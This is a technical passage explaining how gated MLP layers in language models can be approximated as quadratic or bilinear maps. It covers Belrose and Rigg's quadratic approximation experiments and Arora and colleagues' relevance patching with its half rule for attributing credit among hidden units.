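One SwiGLU unit shows what the approximation keeps. Let its two projections, t = w·x and z = v·x, be independent standard normal variables. The identity for SiLU splits the unit's value into

½tz + t · (z/2) tanh(z/2).

The first term is already quadratic. The best quadratic approximation of the second is about 0.207t, where 0.207 is the average of (z/2) tanh(z/2). The whole approximation is therefore

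½tz + 0.207t,

or half a bilinear unit plus a linear term. It explains about 82% of the variance in the unit's value. A whole layer could do better or worse, depending on whether the errors of different units cancel or add up.

The same reasoning applies to a SwiGLU or GeGLU layer without biases, as long as x and −x are equally likely. The part of the output that isn't bilinear changes sign when x does, so a quadratic function can match it only through linear terms. The quadratic terms of the best quadratic approximation are therefore half those of the bilinear layer with the same weights. A researcher who ignored the activation function would therefore get the right interaction matrices, apart from the factor of one half.

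Real inputs may not be so symmetric. If the average input isn't zero, many gates can be mostly open or mostly closed, and the best quadratic terms differ from the simple bilinear ones. Belrose and Rigg's method can account for a non-zero mean, but real activations also differ from a Gaussian distribution in other ways. They suggest starting with the Gaussian solution and adjusting it on real samples.

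Their experiments used an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. A quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs on artificial inputs drawn from a mixture of Gaussians, one for each digit, which imitates MNIST well. Calculating the quadratic exactly for this mixture would have required a covariance matrix with about 95 billion entries, which was too large, so they started from the solution for standard normal inputs and improved it by gradient descent.

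Belrose and Rigg also tested whether an approximation reveals something the original network uses. They found the ten input directions that the linear approximation depends on and removed them from the images. Removing four reduced the original network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten left it near chance, although people could still read the digits. This is better evidence than similar loss, because an explanation found in the approximation correctly predicted how the original would fail. However, the network was very small, and the test used the linear approximation instead of the quadratic one.

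One of the method's two serious problems for language models is storage. With d hidden units and k inputs, a polynomial of degree n requires a tensor with dkⁿ entries. For 14,336 units and 4,096 inputs, that is about 240 billion entries for degree 2 and nearly a quadrillion for degree 3. Belrose and Rigg regard degree 2 as the practical limit for large models, and say that their method alone can do little if the quadratic fit is poor. Storage matters less when studying one output direction, because its quadratic terms fit in a single interaction matrix.

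The other problem is that nobody knows how well the approximation would fit. The formulas cover gated layers, but the experiments didn't test them, and Belrose and Rigg leave transformers to future work. Even an approximation that explained 95% of the variance would leave some unexplained, as an SAE does. The missing 5% could include rare but important behaviour, so the approximation would lack the guarantee that makes bilinear layers attractive.

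### Freezing the switch for one input

A gated layer becomes exactly bilinear if one records the switches for an input and then treats them as constants. Arora and colleagues do this in relevance patching, the attribution method behind their small circuits in Llama. If s now stands for the list of recorded switch values, the frozen layer computes

P((Wx) ⊙ (s ⊙ (Vx))).

This is a bilinear layer with each row of V multiplied by a fixed number. Its output matches the original layer's exactly on the recorded input but generally differs on other inputs. The method also freezes the attention patterns and the number each normalisation layer divides by, so only the MLPs in the copy are nonlinear.

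Arora and colleagues use the frozen copy to divide credit for an answer among the hidden units. The usual method for a linear function is to multiply each input by the slope of the output with respect to it. These products add up to the output, but in a bilinear layer they add up to twice the output.

Take the unit with w·x = 2 and v·x = 3. Its switch is 0.953, so its value is 0.953 · 2 · 3 = 5.72. Multiplying inputs by slopes gives one contribution through each projection:

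0.953 · (2 · 3 + 3 · 2) = 11.43.

Each contribution equals the unit's full value, because the slope with respect to one projection includes the other projection as a factor. By Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, if every term of a function has degree k, the products of each input and its slope add up to k times the output, and k is 2 here.

The half rule corrects this by dividing the slope by two at every such multiplication. Each projection then receives 2.86, and the total is correct. Without the rule, the error would double at every gated layer along a path, so the score of a path through ten of them would be 1,024 times too large.

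The equal split is a convention. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) instead freezes the whole output of the activation function, so only w·x can vary and the layer is linear for that input, with no need for the half rule. Suppose one feature supplies all of w·x and another supplies all of v·x. The half rule gives each of them 2.86. Freezing the whole activation gives the first feature 5.72 and the second nothing, although the unit would output zero without the second. Both methods reproduce the output exactly, so exactness alone doesn't determine which features should get the credit.

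The frozen copy can also be wrong about what would happen if the input changed. Compare the slope of SiLU with the slope of its frozen version, which is simply the recorded switch:

| Gate input | Slope of SiLU | Slope with the switch frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −3 | −0.09 | 0.05 |

At a gate input of −3, raising the input slightly makes SiLU more negative, but the frozen copy predicts that it becomes less negative. The copy gets the direction wrong whenever the gate input is below about −1.28. The slopes there are small, but closed gates are common and their effects add up.

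Arora and colleagues guard against such errors by testing every circuit on the original model. They also tried the method on a public benchmark for finding circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs. The score is the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over a range of circuit sizes, so lower is better. On Llama 3.1, relevance patching and a simpler method that uses ordinary slopes both averaged 0.08, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. Freezing the switches therefore made the results neither better nor worse overall at this coarser level.

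Relevance patching draws on both sides of the dispute. The hidden units supply its candidates, so the results depend on those units being a good basis. The method scores the candidates with one backward pass by treating the layer's gates as fixed, which gives the layer a bilinear form. Arora and colleagues acknowledge the connection and cite Pearce and colleagues' work on bilinear MLPs.

For a given token, the frozen layer has an interaction matrix for every output direction, and researchers could take the combination further by decomposing each matrix into eigenvectors. Tarasov and colleagues describe a related method, TensorLens, which rewrites a whole transformer as one linear operator that depends on the input. The operator covers attention and normalisation as well as MLPs, but it would have about 168 billion entries for a prompt of 100 tokens and a width of 4,096.

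Such descriptions are more useful when the switches vary less between inputs. If the important units had similar switch values across all 50 state-capital questions, for example, a single interaction matrix might explain the layer's part in all of them. If the values varied widely, each question would need its own matrix, and a list of the active units might be shorter. Researchers could measure this in Llama without training anything, by recording the switches for each question and checking how well the matrix from one question predicts the layer's output on the others.
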